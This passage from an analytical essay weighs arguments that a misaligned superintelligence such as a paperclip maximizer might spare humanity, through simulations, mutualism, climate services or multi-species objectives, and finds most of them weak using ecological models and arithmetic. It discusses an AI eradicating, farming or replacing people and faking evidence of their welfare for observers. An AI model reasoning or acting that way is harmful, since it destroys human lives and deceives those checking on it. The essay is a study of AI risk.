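Yudkowsky answers by comparing this with asking a billionaire for a few spare dollars. The same share of a $10 billion fortune is $4.50. The billionaire would hardly miss it, but a stranger who pointed this out would probably not get the money. Anyone else could make the same argument, and giving $4.50 to each of the world's eight billion people would take $36 billion, more than three times what he has.

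A slight concern for people might be enough to make a superintelligence give up the Earth's small share of sunlight, but the paperclip maximizer has no such concern. It considers only how many clips it could make with that light. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, several thousand times as much power as humanity now uses. Habitats would need far less. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and if crops turn 1 per cent of the light they receive into food, each person needs 10,000 watts of light. Eight billion people would need 8 × 10¹³ watts, about one two-thousandth of what falls on the Earth.

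Whether the small fraction matters depends on the kind of benefit humans provide. Suppose keeping them raises the chance that the system's whole project succeeds by one in a billion. That benefit grows with the project and is worth more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the project's resources, so the system should give up the sunlight. Turchin compares fractions because his wagers are mostly of this kind. But suppose humans would instead provide one discovery, worth a billion clips. Its value would be the same whether the system had one star or a hundred billion, and keeping the Earth would mean giving up far more clips than that in either case.

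Even in the first case, the system would have to decide whether it needed the Earth. Keeping people in habitats might raise its chance of success just as much, using far less light and almost none of the matter. The sunlight calculation also leaves out the planet's matter. The Earth receives half a billionth of the Sun's light but contains half of the accessible solid matter.

### Studying its own origins

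In the discussion under *Wanted*, a reader who answered Sotala's request in 2012 described a use for humans that would apply even to systems with no human values. The reader argued that a wide range of superintelligences would preserve their history and run simulations of it, because aliens might one day threaten them and the course of events that led from humans to AI would be one of their few clues to what aliens could be like. The claim covered even a system that wanted only atoms of gold, though the reader did not extend it to all superintelligences, or even to 99 per cent of the likely ones.

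Another reader agreed that the motive was real but thought it would do little for people. It would not protect the lifespan or quality of life of the humans involved, whether they were simulations, brains in vats or residents of a staged town like the one in *The Truman Show*. An accurate reconstruction of history would suggest short lives and poor conditions, since most people in the past had both. The project would also use only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources, because each further effort to model aliens would yield fewer useful insights.

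A third participant thought that one generation of living humans would provide more than enough data. The first reader's estimate was closer to billions of years, because information about aliens could be a matter of survival and humans were a clue that the system would find hard to exhaust. The replies suggested other subjects that might be better to study, including the history of the AIs themselves, other living species, organisms designed to test particular hypotheses, and a few humans raised for experiments. The first reader answered that leaving humans out would skip some of the most interesting parts of the system's own origins, but had no great objection to experiments that created living people.

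The objection about lifespan and quality of life is the stronger of the two. Another problem with the argument from origins is that the events that lead a species to build AI are over once it has built it. Humans who live on afterwards, knowing that a superintelligence exists, are a poor guide to those events. The superintelligence would learn more from records, interviews with people who were there, and simulations of the years before.

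*Our Reality* takes the idea further but disagrees about the resources, arguing that paperclip maximizers would devote a significant amount to working out which other superintelligences they will meet. It also argues that we are probably living in one of the resulting simulations. Even if this is right, it does not help the original humans, because a paperclip maximizer could run the simulations after those humans were dead.

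The simulated people might not last long either. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, an essay on whether altruists should focus on the near or the far future, argues that there is a real chance that most copies of us live in relatively short-lived simulations run by superintelligent civilisations. If a system wanted to know how species come to build AI, the obvious time to stop each run would be when the AI appeared.

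Turchin suggests that an AI could trade information about humans with alien AIs, or sell humans to a benevolent one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar possibility as the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived, meets distant aliens, and sells them a copy, which they run for their own purposes. The digital humans in this "alien zoo" could debate whether everyone had technically died, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider it a happy ending. An AI that sells information also has a good reason to prefer records to people, because it can sell a copy of a record and keep the original.

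### Why copies might not be enough

One reply is that a simulation can be wrong, and the system would need real people to find out. A model trained on what humans have done might fail badly in circumstances they have never faced. This is a good reason to keep some people, but usually not many. If the system compares its predictions with the choices of n randomly chosen people, the margin of error in its measured success rate is about 1/√n. With 10,000 people, it could measure the rate to within one percentage point, whether the population was eight million or eight billion. At 10 tons each, those 10,000 people would need 100,000 tons of habitat, about a millionth of what eight billion people would need.

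Some behaviour appears only in large societies, so the system could not check its model of a global financial panic by watching ten thousand people in a habitat. It would need something close to the whole world, or it could test the model on history by fitting it to events up to 1990 and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. The historical test needs nobody alive, but it covers only the kinds of event that have already happened. Either way, the system would stop needing people once it trusted its model enough for its purposes.

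Another reply, from the argument against interference in *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, is that observation works best on an undisturbed society. This is the only one of these replies that supports leaving people free on Earth, because moving them into habitats would severely disturb them. Leaving them there forgoes more clips than any other option in the table, so the extra information from an undisturbed society would have to be worth around 6 × 10²⁷ clips. Nobody has suggested what information could be worth that much. The system might also not need the Earth, since people in a good enough simulation would not know that anyone had disturbed them.

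Living people might also be useful as proof of good behaviour. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that a superintelligence could spare its creators so that any aliens it met would trust it. A record of dead humans would not do this. The resources needed to keep people alive even become an advantage, because sparing them with little sacrifice proves little. The essay suggests that much greater generosity would be a more reliable signal.

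But the essay also reports a friend's objection, "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" If distant observers cannot easily check how people are doing, killing them and faking the evidence might take fewer resources than keeping them alive. If the observers expected this, they might ignore the evidence, and the system would gain nothing by producing it, real or fake. The essay offers no strong response, except that a system that really had kept its creators alive would want to make this easy to check, and might welcome visitors. It also admits that "preserve" could mean anything from a thriving humanity to one kept alive in conditions that people today would not think worth living in.

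The last reply is that sufficiently detailed simulations might be conscious people. If so, a system that replaced humans with simulations would not have ended human experience, and someone who cares mainly about that experience continuing might count this as a kind of survival. It could also be much worse than extinction. Suppose the system reruns the last ten years before superintelligence a thousand times, with eight billion people in each run, and ends each run once it has the information it needs. The simulated people would live through 80 trillion years of experience in total, including every illness and war of the decade a thousand times over. The possibility that simulated people can suffer is a strong moral reason not to run such simulations. But the paperclip maximizer considers only what affects the number of paperclips, and the simulations would use the same computing power whether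 or not anyone in them suffered.

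## Mutual benefit and indifference between species

A superintelligence with little use for humans might still leave them alone if getting rid of them was more trouble than it was worth. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that some form of coexistence is the most likely outcome, even if the system's goals clash with people's. His evidence comes mainly from nature, where species of very different power live side by side.

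He is answering a parable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant. Bostrom leaves the ending open, but it is easy to guess. Brennan-Marquez replies that most pairs of species get on better than owls and sparrows. Some live in mutualism, a relation from which each gains, as when bees pollinate crops and people look after bees. Others avoid each other because fighting would take more effort, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most often the stronger species takes no notice of the weaker, as people take no notice of plankton. The argument then runs as follows:

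1. When powerful agents have had conflicting goals, they have usually ended up in mutualism, avoidance or indifference. One side has rarely destroyed or enslaved the other.
2. Greater capability makes killing cheaper, but it makes cooperation and avoidance cheaper too.
3. Capability alone therefore gives no reason to expect a different mix of outcomes between humans and AI.
4. So an AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

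Brennan-Marquez thinks coexistence is much more likely than disaster, but he does not rule disaster out. An AI whose goal was to make the Earth a perfect sphere, for instance, might well end human civilisation.

### Bees, geladas, jellyfish and plankton

Bees are good evidence that a strong species can have selfish reasons to look after a weak one. Beekeepers treat their hives for mites, and every February they truck most of the commercial hives in the United States to California to pollinate the almond trees. Wild bees also pollinate crops, but they fare worse than farmed honeybees. The rusty patched bumblebee used to be common in the eastern United States, and has been federally listed as endangered since 2017. A farmer who leaves land for wild bees shares the benefit with his neighbours, so few farmers do it. A single superintelligence would get the whole benefit of a useful species and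 might take better care of it, at least until it found something more useful.

Brennan-Marquez's most surprising example is the gelada, an Ethiopian monkey that lets wolves wander among its young. He reports a hypothesis that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help them find rodents. *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents* (Venkataraman, Kerby and colleagues, 2015) confirmed that the wolves benefit but found no detectable benefit to the monkeys. Wolves caught a rodent in 16 of 24 attempts among geladas, but in only 15 of 61 attempts alone. They did not catch more rodents per hour, so the main gain may be that they waste less energy on failed attempts.

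Geladas and wolves are also close to equal in strength. A male gelada weighs about 19 kilograms, as much as the largest wolves. In more than eight years, the researchers recorded only one wolf seizing a young gelada, and dozens of monkeys mobbed the wolf until it dropped the youngster unharmed. The peace therefore probably depends partly on the threat of retaliation, which is less reassuring for humans, who might be unable to threaten a superintelligence. Domestic dogs on the same plateau, hunting in packs of up to three, killed three geladas in ten encounters.

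People and jellyfish can avoid each other because they want different things. People don't want to build houses in the open sea, for example. When the two do conflict, people kill jellyfish in large numbers, and South Korean engineers have built robots to shred them. Brennan-Marquez accepts this local violence because it doesn't come close to wiping out jellyfish. But a paperclip maximizer would have its own uses for the land humans live on.

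Indifference is safe only while the stronger party leaves the weaker one's surroundings alone. Hardly anyone has anything against emperor penguins, yet IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) projects that their numbers will halve by the 2080s because a warming climate is changing the sea ice. Brennan-Marquez grants that people have harmed rainforest species just as unthinkingly, and says the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

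One of his examples of a harmless goal is to master Go exhaustively. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A system that took the goal literally would always seek more computers, as would one computing ever more digits of pi. Goals that sound modest can require unlimited resources, so it is hard to tell how many goals would leave people undisturbed.

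### What greater capability makes cheaper

Grace (2023), a researcher on the future of AI, gives some support to the claim that capability helps cooperation as much as killing. She asks why people don't trade with ants, and estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, less than a human cleaner would charge. She argues that people don't make such trades because they can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. If they could, even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would be a bargain worth making. An AI could talk to people, so it could make deals with them that people can't make with ants. But Grace concedes that humans will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

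Brennan-Marquez also argues that greater capability would make it easier for an AI both to kill people and to avoid them. For example, if new technology let people kill whole schools of jellyfish, it might also let each diver deal with the one jellyfish in his way, and nobody would bother with the rest. Whether an AI killed people or avoided them would depend on which was easier.

This leaves out a cost that capability does not lower. A system that avoids humans gives up the land and materials they occupy. Let E be the effort of eradicating them, A the effort of avoiding them, and R the value of the resources they keep. Coexistence is cheaper if

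A + R < E.

If the system becomes c times as capable, and both efforts shrink by that factor, the condition becomes

R < (E − A) / c.

Suppose a system would initially lose E = 100 by eradicating people, or A = 10 by avoiding them plus R = 20 from coexisting with them. E and A shrink in proportion as its capability, c, grows, but R stays fixed. At c = 1, the system would lose 30 by coexisting and 100 by eradicating people, so it leaves them alone. At c = 10, it would lose 1 + 20 = 21 by coexisting and only 10 by eradicating them. The two losses are equal at c = 4.5. For any R above zero, eradication becomes the smaller loss beyond some level of capability, even if A is zero. The result is different if humans provide a benefit at least as large as R. Coexistence therefore depends on mutualism, and on whether the system could get the same benefit elsewhere at a smaller loss.

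Whaling followed this pattern. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports that sei whale hunting peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s, as better technology made offshore whaling more efficient. People could also have used better ships to avoid whales, but they hunted them because whales were worth money. By the mid-1970s only about 15,000 mature animals remained. Numbers have tripled since countries protected the species, though they may still be 50 to 70 per cent below the 1956 level. The recovery shows that a powerful species can change its behaviour, but humans did so partly because they cared about whales.

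### Which species to count

Brennan-Marquez's case rests on a base rate, the share of past relations between species that ended badly. He notes that humans live in avoidance or indifference with far more sea species than the total number of mammal species they have ever met. But the rate depends on which pairs of species are counted. If every pair counts, almost all are peaceful, because most pairs, such as emperor penguins and cacti, never meet.

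Suppose a powerful newcomer affects 1,000 species. Of these, 900 are small sea creatures, and 1 per cent of them die out. The other 100 are large land animals, and 70 per cent of them die out. The overall extinction rate is then

(9 + 70) / 1,000 = 7.9 per cent.

A species that knew only this average would feel fairly safe. If it was a large land animal, it would be wrong.

The numbers above are invented, but the real losses among large animals were of similar size. Barnosky, Koch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that Australia lost about 88 per cent of its large-animal genera (groups of closely related species) in roughly the last 50,000 years of the ice ages, and North America lost 72 per cent. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about 18 per cent. Researchers still disagree about how much the changing climate contributed, but on many continents and islands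 the losses followed people's arrival. Africa's smaller losses suggest that species do better when they have a long time to adapt to a dangerous neighbour, and humans might have only a few years to adapt to a superintelligence.

Humans resemble the large animals more than the plankton. They occupy fertile land, use a lot of energy and could interfere with an AI's plans. Neanderthals and Denisovans, the species most like modern humans, both disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, although some of their DNA survives in people today. Researchers still dispute how much competition contributed to their disappearance.

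Looking only at surviving species also makes coexistence seem more common than it was. Suppose settlers reach an island with 100 species of bird and wipe out 40. A visitor a thousand years later would find 60 species, all living alongside people, and might conclude that birds and people always coexist. New Zealand's nine species of moa, a large flightless bird, all died out within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival, so they are missing from any list of species that coexist with people today.

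Current extinction figures partly support both sides. According to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026), the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List covered 180,090 species in December 2026, and 50,633 of them, or 28 per cent, were at risk of extinction. This percentage does not apply to all species, because biologists did not choose which species to assess at random. For this reason, Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives shares only for groups with more than 80 per cent of their species assessed. Species that have died out since 1500 make up well under 1 per cent of the list, which fits Brennan-Marquez's view that outright eradication is rare.

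But the official count of extinctions lags behind the extinctions themselves. Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reports that the July 2026 Red List update confirmed the extinction of five marsupials, and Artensterben's *Bettongia penicillata* points out that many of the newly listed species had vanished decades earlier. A species can also lose most of its members without being counted as extinct. In 2018 Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that wild mammals make up about 4 per cent of the total mass of mammals, while humans and their livestock make up the rest. The Wildlife Society reports that 61 per cent of bird species are in decline, with habitat loss among the main causes.

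Freshwater mussels and snails are a particularly awkward case for the argument, because neither people's indifference nor the animals' usefulness has protected them. People are not hostile to them, and mussels help people by filtering algae and bacteria out of rivers. Yet Tierwelt reports that 44 per cent of the 5,586 species assessed are at risk and 4 per cent have already died out, mostly because of pollution and the water that people, especially farmers, take from rivers.

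### When competitors can coexist

Ecologists have a simple model of what happens when two species need some of the same resources. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed it independently, starting in the 1920s. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the two populations. Each has a growth rate r and a carrying capacity K, the largest population its surroundings could support if the other species were absent. Then

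dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂.

The amount in each bracket is the room a species has left. The number α₂₁ measures how much of species 2's room one member of species 1 takes up, compared with one member of species 2. If α₂₁ is 0.5, two members of species 1 crowd out one member of species 2.

The two species can coexist stably if each can grow from small numbers when the other is at full strength. For species 2, this means that K₂ − α₂₁K₁ must be above zero. The two conditions are therefore

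α₂₁ < K₂ / K₁ and α₁₂ < K₁ / K₂.

Suppose an island could support 1,000 machines or 10 people. People survive only if

α₂₁ < 10 / 1,000 = 0.01,

so each machine must take less than 1 per cent of the room one person needs. This is stricter than it sounds. If machines and people used exactly the same land, each machine would take a thousandth of the island and each person would need a tenth of it. A machine would then take exactly 1 per cent of a person's room, and a full population of machines would leave nothing. People can hold on only if there is something on the island that they can use and the machines do not.

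If each machine takes 0.5 per cent of the room one person needs, 1,000 machines take half of the island's room for people. If people take no room from the machines, the island ends up with 1,000 machines and five people. If each machine takes 2 per cent, 1,000 machines would take twice the room available for people, and the people die out.

Coexistence can also end without each machine becoming more harmful. Suppose each machine still takes 0.5 per cent of one person's room, but better technology lets the island support 3,000 machines. Together they would take the room of 15 people, on an island with room for only ten. People would be permanently safe only if the number of machines stayed below 2,000. A growing superintelligence would raise its own carrying capacity, so it would have to keep reducing what each machine took from people just to leave them no worse off.

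The model does not assume hostility. If the machines helped people, as in mutualism, α₂₁ would be negative and the island could support more than ten people. If the machines needed nothing that people need, α₂₁ would be zero and the number of machines would not affect the human population. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect a positive α₂₁, since nearly any goal would give a system uses for land, matter and energy.

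The biologist Georgy Gause tested the idea in the 1930s by growing *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in glass tubes. When two species ate the same suspended bacteria, one drove the other to extinction. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Something similar happens between the Ethiopian wolf and its relative the African wolf. *Competition between sympatric wolf taxa* records 82 meetings, of which 94 per cent were hostile. Ethiopian wolves tended to win in untouched habitat and African wolves on land that people and livestock had disturbed, so each has somewhere it can survive. As people take over more of the plateau, the Ethiopian wolf's share of the land shrinks.

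Real species also survive in ways the model leaves out, such as by finding refuges the competitor has not reached. Unlike a *Paramecium*, a superintelligence could decide to hold back, but it would need a reason to do so, and the equations don't include one.

### The balance of nature

Brennan-Marquez ends by predicting equilibrium between humans and AI, but an equilibrium need not include humans. In the equations above, 1,000 machines and no people is an equilibrium, and it is the stable one if each machine takes 2 per cent of a person's room. Many people take the word to mean that no species will disappear, perhaps because of an old belief that nature keeps its species in balance. Herodotus, for example, thought that providence had given timid animals many young and fierce ones few so that neither would die out.

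Ecologists gave up the belief in a balance of nature because the evidence went against it. Charles Elton, who studied swings in the numbers of voles and lynx, wrote in 1930 that the balance does not exist and perhaps never has. Pollen in old lake mud later showed that each kind of tree moved north at its own speed when the ice sheets retreated, so forests that look ancient and settled are fairly recent mixtures.

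In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. With no predators and plenty of lichen, they had multiplied to about 6,000 by 1963. They had also eaten most of the lichen, and after the next winter only 42 were left. The herd later died out. Lack of food limited the reindeer, as it limits every population, but it did not preserve a viable herd or protect the lichen.

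A richer mix of species need not be steadier either. In 1972 Robert May analysed large systems with random interactions and found that they are almost certain to be stable only if

σ √(SC) < 1,

where S is the number of species, C is the share of pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction compared with the strength with which each species limits itself. If σ is 0.2 and a quarter of the pairs interact, the system becomes unstable at about 100 species. Real ecosystems are not random, and their structure may make them steadier than this. But May's result removed the assumption that diversity brings stability by itself, which some arguments for keeping humans still make.

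Another version of the belief held that animals evolve restraint. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals breed less than they could, so that their group doesn't exhaust its food. David Lack, John Maynard Smith and George Williams objected that animals that bred more would outnumber those that held back. Suppose that one bird in a flock of 100 raises three chicks while the others hold back and raise two, and that the young inherit their parents' habits. The line that raises three grows 1.5 times as fast as the rest, and after 12 generations it makes up more than half of the flock, even if the whole flock then starves.

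Some biologists still defend a limited form of group selection, which can work if groups compete strongly and rarely mix. Restraint for the good of *other* species is much harder to explain. Darwin wrote that a single structure formed only for another species' good would destroy his theory. Mutualism lasts because each partner gains, and partners cheat when they can. Some short-tongued bumblebees bite a hole in the base of a clover flower and take the nectar without pollinating it. Nature has no general tendency toward mutual benefit that a superintelligence would inherit or have to obey, so each case for mutual benefit has to show what the partners gain.

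### Horses and hens

A partnership can also end when one side finds something better. The number of British working horses fell after 1901, and the American decline was larger. Farms in the United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, and growing their feed took up about a quarter of the country's cropland. As tractors and lorries replaced them, farmers bred fewer foals, and many of the animals were made into pet food. By 1960, only about three million were left.

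Horses had worked with people for thousands of years, and their numbers on American farms were still rising just before the decline, so their past was a poor guide to their future. Numbers have since partly recovered, and the American Horse Council counted about seven million in 2017. Most of these horses are kept because people enjoy riding, racing and owning them, so the recovery reflects what people value.

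Chickens are still useful to people, and more than 20 billion are alive at any time. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* counts this as a success. It argues that a superhuman AI would protect humans as partners in a symbiosis, just as people breed and feed cows, pigs and chickens, which no longer have to look for their own food. A commenter on the essay replies that this partnership involves starving ageing hens to start them laying again, grinding up male chicks when they hatch because they will never lay, and raising turkeys too heavy to stand. The commenter imagines humans bred to be clever enough to repair an AI but not to fight it.

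Farmers usually crowd hens for profit, not out of malice. Suppose a shed holds 10,000 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year, or 3 million in total. If the farmer squeezes in 15,000 hens, each lays only 270, but the total rises to just over 4 million. Crowding harms every hen, but it is profitable as long as the extra eggs bring in more than the extra hens cost.

Breeding changes the animals themselves. In a 2014 study, Zuidhof and colleagues raised chicken breeds from 1957 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kilograms on average and the 2005 breed weighed 4.2. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that some modern chickens grow such large breasts that they cannot walk. It adds that even farmers with closer relationships to their cattle do not let them choose their mates, because too much money depends on the calves.

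An animal's usefulness to humans sometimes improves its life. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected hens by the egg output of whole cages instead of single birds. Aggressive hens reduce a cage's output by killing their cage-mates, so his method favoured peaceful birds. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in the cages fell from 68 per cent to about 9. The hens were much better off because their suffering had been reducing the number of eggs. But Muir had bred the hens to suit the cage, and a bigger cage would have had to bring in enough extra income to cover its cost.

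Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI might in some sense farm people, but doubts that this would be a catastrophe. He gives the example of Bengal cats, which no longer need to spend energy finding food. However, breeders created the Bengal by crossing house cats with wild leopard cats, so the breed never lived in the wild. Bengals are also comfortable because their owners are fond of them. A paperclip maximizer would have no such fondness for people, so a cat kept only for its fur would be a closer comparison.

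### Keeping the Earth cool

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things regulate conditions on Earth, thought that machines would need this service too. In *Novacene*, a book he published in 2019, at the age of 99, he predicted that electronic beings would soon arise and think up to 10,000 times as fast as people. He expected them to keep the living world going for their own sake:

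1. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, so the Earth will overheat unless something cools it.
2. Living things cool it, partly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
3. Machines on Earth need it to stay cool as much as people do.
4. They will therefore help to preserve living things, including humans, at least at first.

Lovelock's argument is better than most of its kind because he names a specific service and explains why almost any machine on Earth would want it. He also anticipated the objection that machines can work at far higher temperatures than people can. He accepted this, but thought that an ocean-covered planet would become corrosive and destructive above about 50 °C.

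Biologists objected to Lovelock's older Gaia theory for the same reason they had objected to Wynne-Edwards's ideas. Planets don't breed, so evolution could not have selected the Earth for keeping itself habitable. Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb sunlight and do best when it is cold, while white ones reflect it and do best when it is hot. As the sun brightens, white daisies spread and cool the planet, although each daisy simply grows when the temperature suits it. The model shows that regulation can arise without selection among planets, but not that it always will. Living things on the real Earth have sometimes destabilized the climate. Microbes that began to produce oxygen may have helped to set off a global ice age more than two billion years ago.

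Even if life does cool the Earth, a superintelligence could do it in other ways. The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel designed a swarm of small sunshades, floating between the Earth and the Sun, that would block 1.8 per cent of sunlight and weigh about 20 million tons. In proportion, blocking 1 per cent would take

20 × 1 / 1.8 ≈ 11 million tons,

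about the weight of all the human brains now alive. The machines would have to add that much every 100 million years and replace parts as they wore out. They would also need to deal with carbon dioxide from volcanoes, which rainwater and rock remove without help from life, though more slowly. For a system that could take planets apart, none of this would be hard. It could also move to the Moon or the asteroids, which have no oceans to boil.

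A young system that could not yet build sunshades would have a reason to leave alone the living world, which works without maintenance and which nobody fully understands. But forests, plankton and soil microbes cool the planet, while people are heating it by burning fossil fuels. The commenter who objected to the treatment of hens pointed out that wiping out humanity would quickly stop those emissions. Lovelock's argument therefore gives a machine more reason to protect algae than to protect people.

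## Optimising for many species at once

Lovelock's machines would look after the living world because it keeps their planet cool. Other writers think a superintelligence would seek the best outcome for all species instead of just for itself. If they are right, humans would not have to provide any service, because human welfare would already be part of the system's goal.

### Identifying with all life

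The essay *Make Superintelligence Loving* argues for this from natural selection:

1. Superintelligences will evolve, and the ones that remain will be those best at surviving.
2. Over a very long time, a system's hardware, software and tasks will all change. Only its will to survive has to stay the same.
3. A system that lasts will therefore come to see that will as its true self.
4. It will recognise the same striving in other living things, and regard them as part of itself too.
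5. This will help it to last, because a varied living world can recover from disasters that would wipe out any one kind of life.

The essay compares the result to a nature-lover's feeling for a tree or for ants. It urges developers to get early AI systems thinking about the very long term while people can still influence those systems.

The fourth step is the weakest. A commenter on *Non competitive superintelligence*, a fuller statement of the argument, could not see why having a feature in one's own identity would lead one to recognise it in others. Even if it did, that recognition might not protect them. A man who wants above all to stay alive can shoot a tiger that is chasing him even though he sees that it wants the same thing.

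Both essays concede that ruthless systems might do better at first. Such systems could then dominate, like the birds that raised more chicks than the rest of their flock. If a ruthless system and a loving one started at the same size and grew by 10 and 9 per cent a year respectively, the ruthless one would be over 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. The loving system can win only if it survives a disaster that destroys its rival before the rival takes over. A comment on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* gives a human precedent. Many indigenous communities lived in balance with nature, but communities that didn't live this way tended to outcompete and exploit them.

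*Non competitive superintelligence* replies that a superintelligence need not wait for selection, because it could foresee the result and identify with other life from the start. But a system that foresees disasters only needs to insure against them, as a merchant can insure a warehouse without regarding it as part of himself.

### Care and intelligence

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, define intelligence in a way that links it to concern for others. They define stress as the gap between how things are for an agent and how they would ideally be, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. They then compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, a dog probably cannot care about something 100 miles away and two months ahead, and people have goals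 that outlast their own lives. An agent that also seeks to relieve other beings' stress has larger goals, so on this definition it is more intelligent.

But large goals are not necessarily kind. A paperclip maximizer that plans to convert a galaxy into paperclips over a billion years has larger goals than even the kindest human, and it can pursue them without caring about anyone else's stress.

Doctor and colleagues also offer the Bodhisattva's vow, a Buddhist promise to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle. This proposal is more modest because a designer would have to apply it. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, similarly want designers to build in "boundless care" for all beings. They add the Buddhist idea of emptiness, which would lead a system to treat every goal as provisional, so that it never became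 fixated on a single goal such as making paperclips. But the system might also treat its care for all beings as provisional.

People who want AI to care about animals don't seem to expect it to happen by itself. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* describes the work as teaching AIs to give animals appropriate moral weight, and warns that shaping the values AIs learn before they take over decisions could be people's last chance to influence how future animals live.

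### Sum, product and worst-off

Even a system that cared about every species would need a way to weigh one against another. Suppose an island produces 100 tons of grain a year for finches and tortoises. Each ton produces three units of welfare if the finches eat it and one if the tortoises do. If the finches get x tons and the tortoises get the rest, the finches' welfare is 3x and the tortoises' is 100 − x.

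A system that maximises the sum of the two wants

3x + (100 − x) = 100 + 2x

to be as large as possible. Every ton it moves to the finches adds two units, so it gives them everything and the tortoises die out.

A system that maximises the product wants the largest value of

3x × (100 − x),

which occurs at x = 50. The finches' advantage makes no difference to the split, because the 3 multiplies every possible score equally.

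A system that maximises the welfare of the worse-off species moves grain until both are equally well off. This happens when 3x = 100 − x, so x = 25.

| What the system maximises | Grain for finches | Grain for tortoises | Welfare of finches | Welfare of tortoises | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Product | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Worse-off species | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

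A balanced objective scores the world by how well every species does, so that none may fall to zero. The product of the two species' welfare and the welfare of the worse-off species are both balanced objectives. Maximising the sum can also leave the tortoises some grain if extra grain benefits a species less the more it already has. For example, if welfare rises with the square root of the grain, and finches still get three times as much welfare as tortoises from a given amount, the sum is largest when the finches have 90 tons and the tortoises have 10.

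A more skilled optimiser would not protect the tortoises. In the original example, a clumsy system that maximised the sum might reach only 90 per cent of the best possible score, or 270, by giving the finches 85 tons and the tortoises 15. A perfect optimiser would give the tortoises nothing. It would also have no reason to adopt a balanced objective, because switching to the product would reduce total welfare, which is its own measure, from 300 to 200.

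Balanced objectives have a technical problem too. If one species dies out by accident, the product is zero whatever the system does next, so the objective gives it no reason to protect the others. A designer could exclude extinct species from the calculation, but then the system could sometimes raise its score by letting a struggling species die.

### One species in 8.7 million

Suppose someone built a superintelligence with a balanced objective. In 2011 Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated that the Earth has about 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex life. If each species' welfare is proportional to its resources, the product of their welfares is largest when all species get equal shares, so humans would get one part in 8.7 million. Humanity's share of the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land would be about 17 square kilometres. At five people per hectare,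 that would feed about 8,500 people.

Real species share land and eat one another, so no system could divide the Earth like this. But the figure shows how little people could expect if a system gave every species equal weight.

Prioritising the worst-off species would be better for humans, because it gives more to species that need more. If humans needed 1,000 times as much land as the average species to do equally well, they would get about 17,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Kuwait. That would feed about 8.5 million people, a thousandth of the present population.

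A system that maximised the product would also have reasons to shrink humanity further whenever that helped enough other species. Suppose it could halve humanity's welfare and thereby raise the welfare of 100 other species by 1 per cent each. Its score would be multiplied by

0.5 × 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.35,

so it would make the trade. People now endanger tens of thousands of species, so it might find many such trades. The product would never let it drive humans extinct, but it could leave very few of them.

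*Moral value for sentient animals*, an essay on designing ethical systems, finds another pressure towards small populations. If each species has a fixed weight that its members share, a hundred people count for as much as ten billion. The system would then prefer fewer people with more resources each, until the population was so small that it risked dying out. The essay suggests letting each member's weight shrink more slowly as the population grows, in proportion to P^(−k), where P is the population and k is a small fraction that someone would have to tune for each species. With k = 0.1, ten times as many people would count for about eight times as much.

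### What to count

Counting individuals instead of species would be worse for humans. The essay puts the number of ants at about 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for every person, and estimates that an ant needs about a ten-millionth of a human's resources. If an ant's welfare counts as much as a person's, a system that maximises total welfare should use each person's resources to support ten million ants. It would eventually phase humans out, or keep a breeding population of about a hundred if its rules forbade extinction, and then replace the ants with something smaller.

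Giving more weight to creatures with richer minds does not easily solve this. A human has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and an ant about 10⁸. The essay's first weighting is the logarithm of this number, which gives each human 14 and each ant 8. Ants would still outweigh humanity by more than a million to one. If the weight is proportional to the number itself, a person counts for a million ants but uses the resources of ten million, so a system would still get ten times as much value by spending the same resources on ants.

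The essay concludes that the system will be indifferent between species only if each creature's weight is proportional to the resources it needs. If a rich society spent a million dollars a year on each person, it would spend about ten cents on each ant. The essay calls this weighting a fudge factor, chosen to get the desired result.

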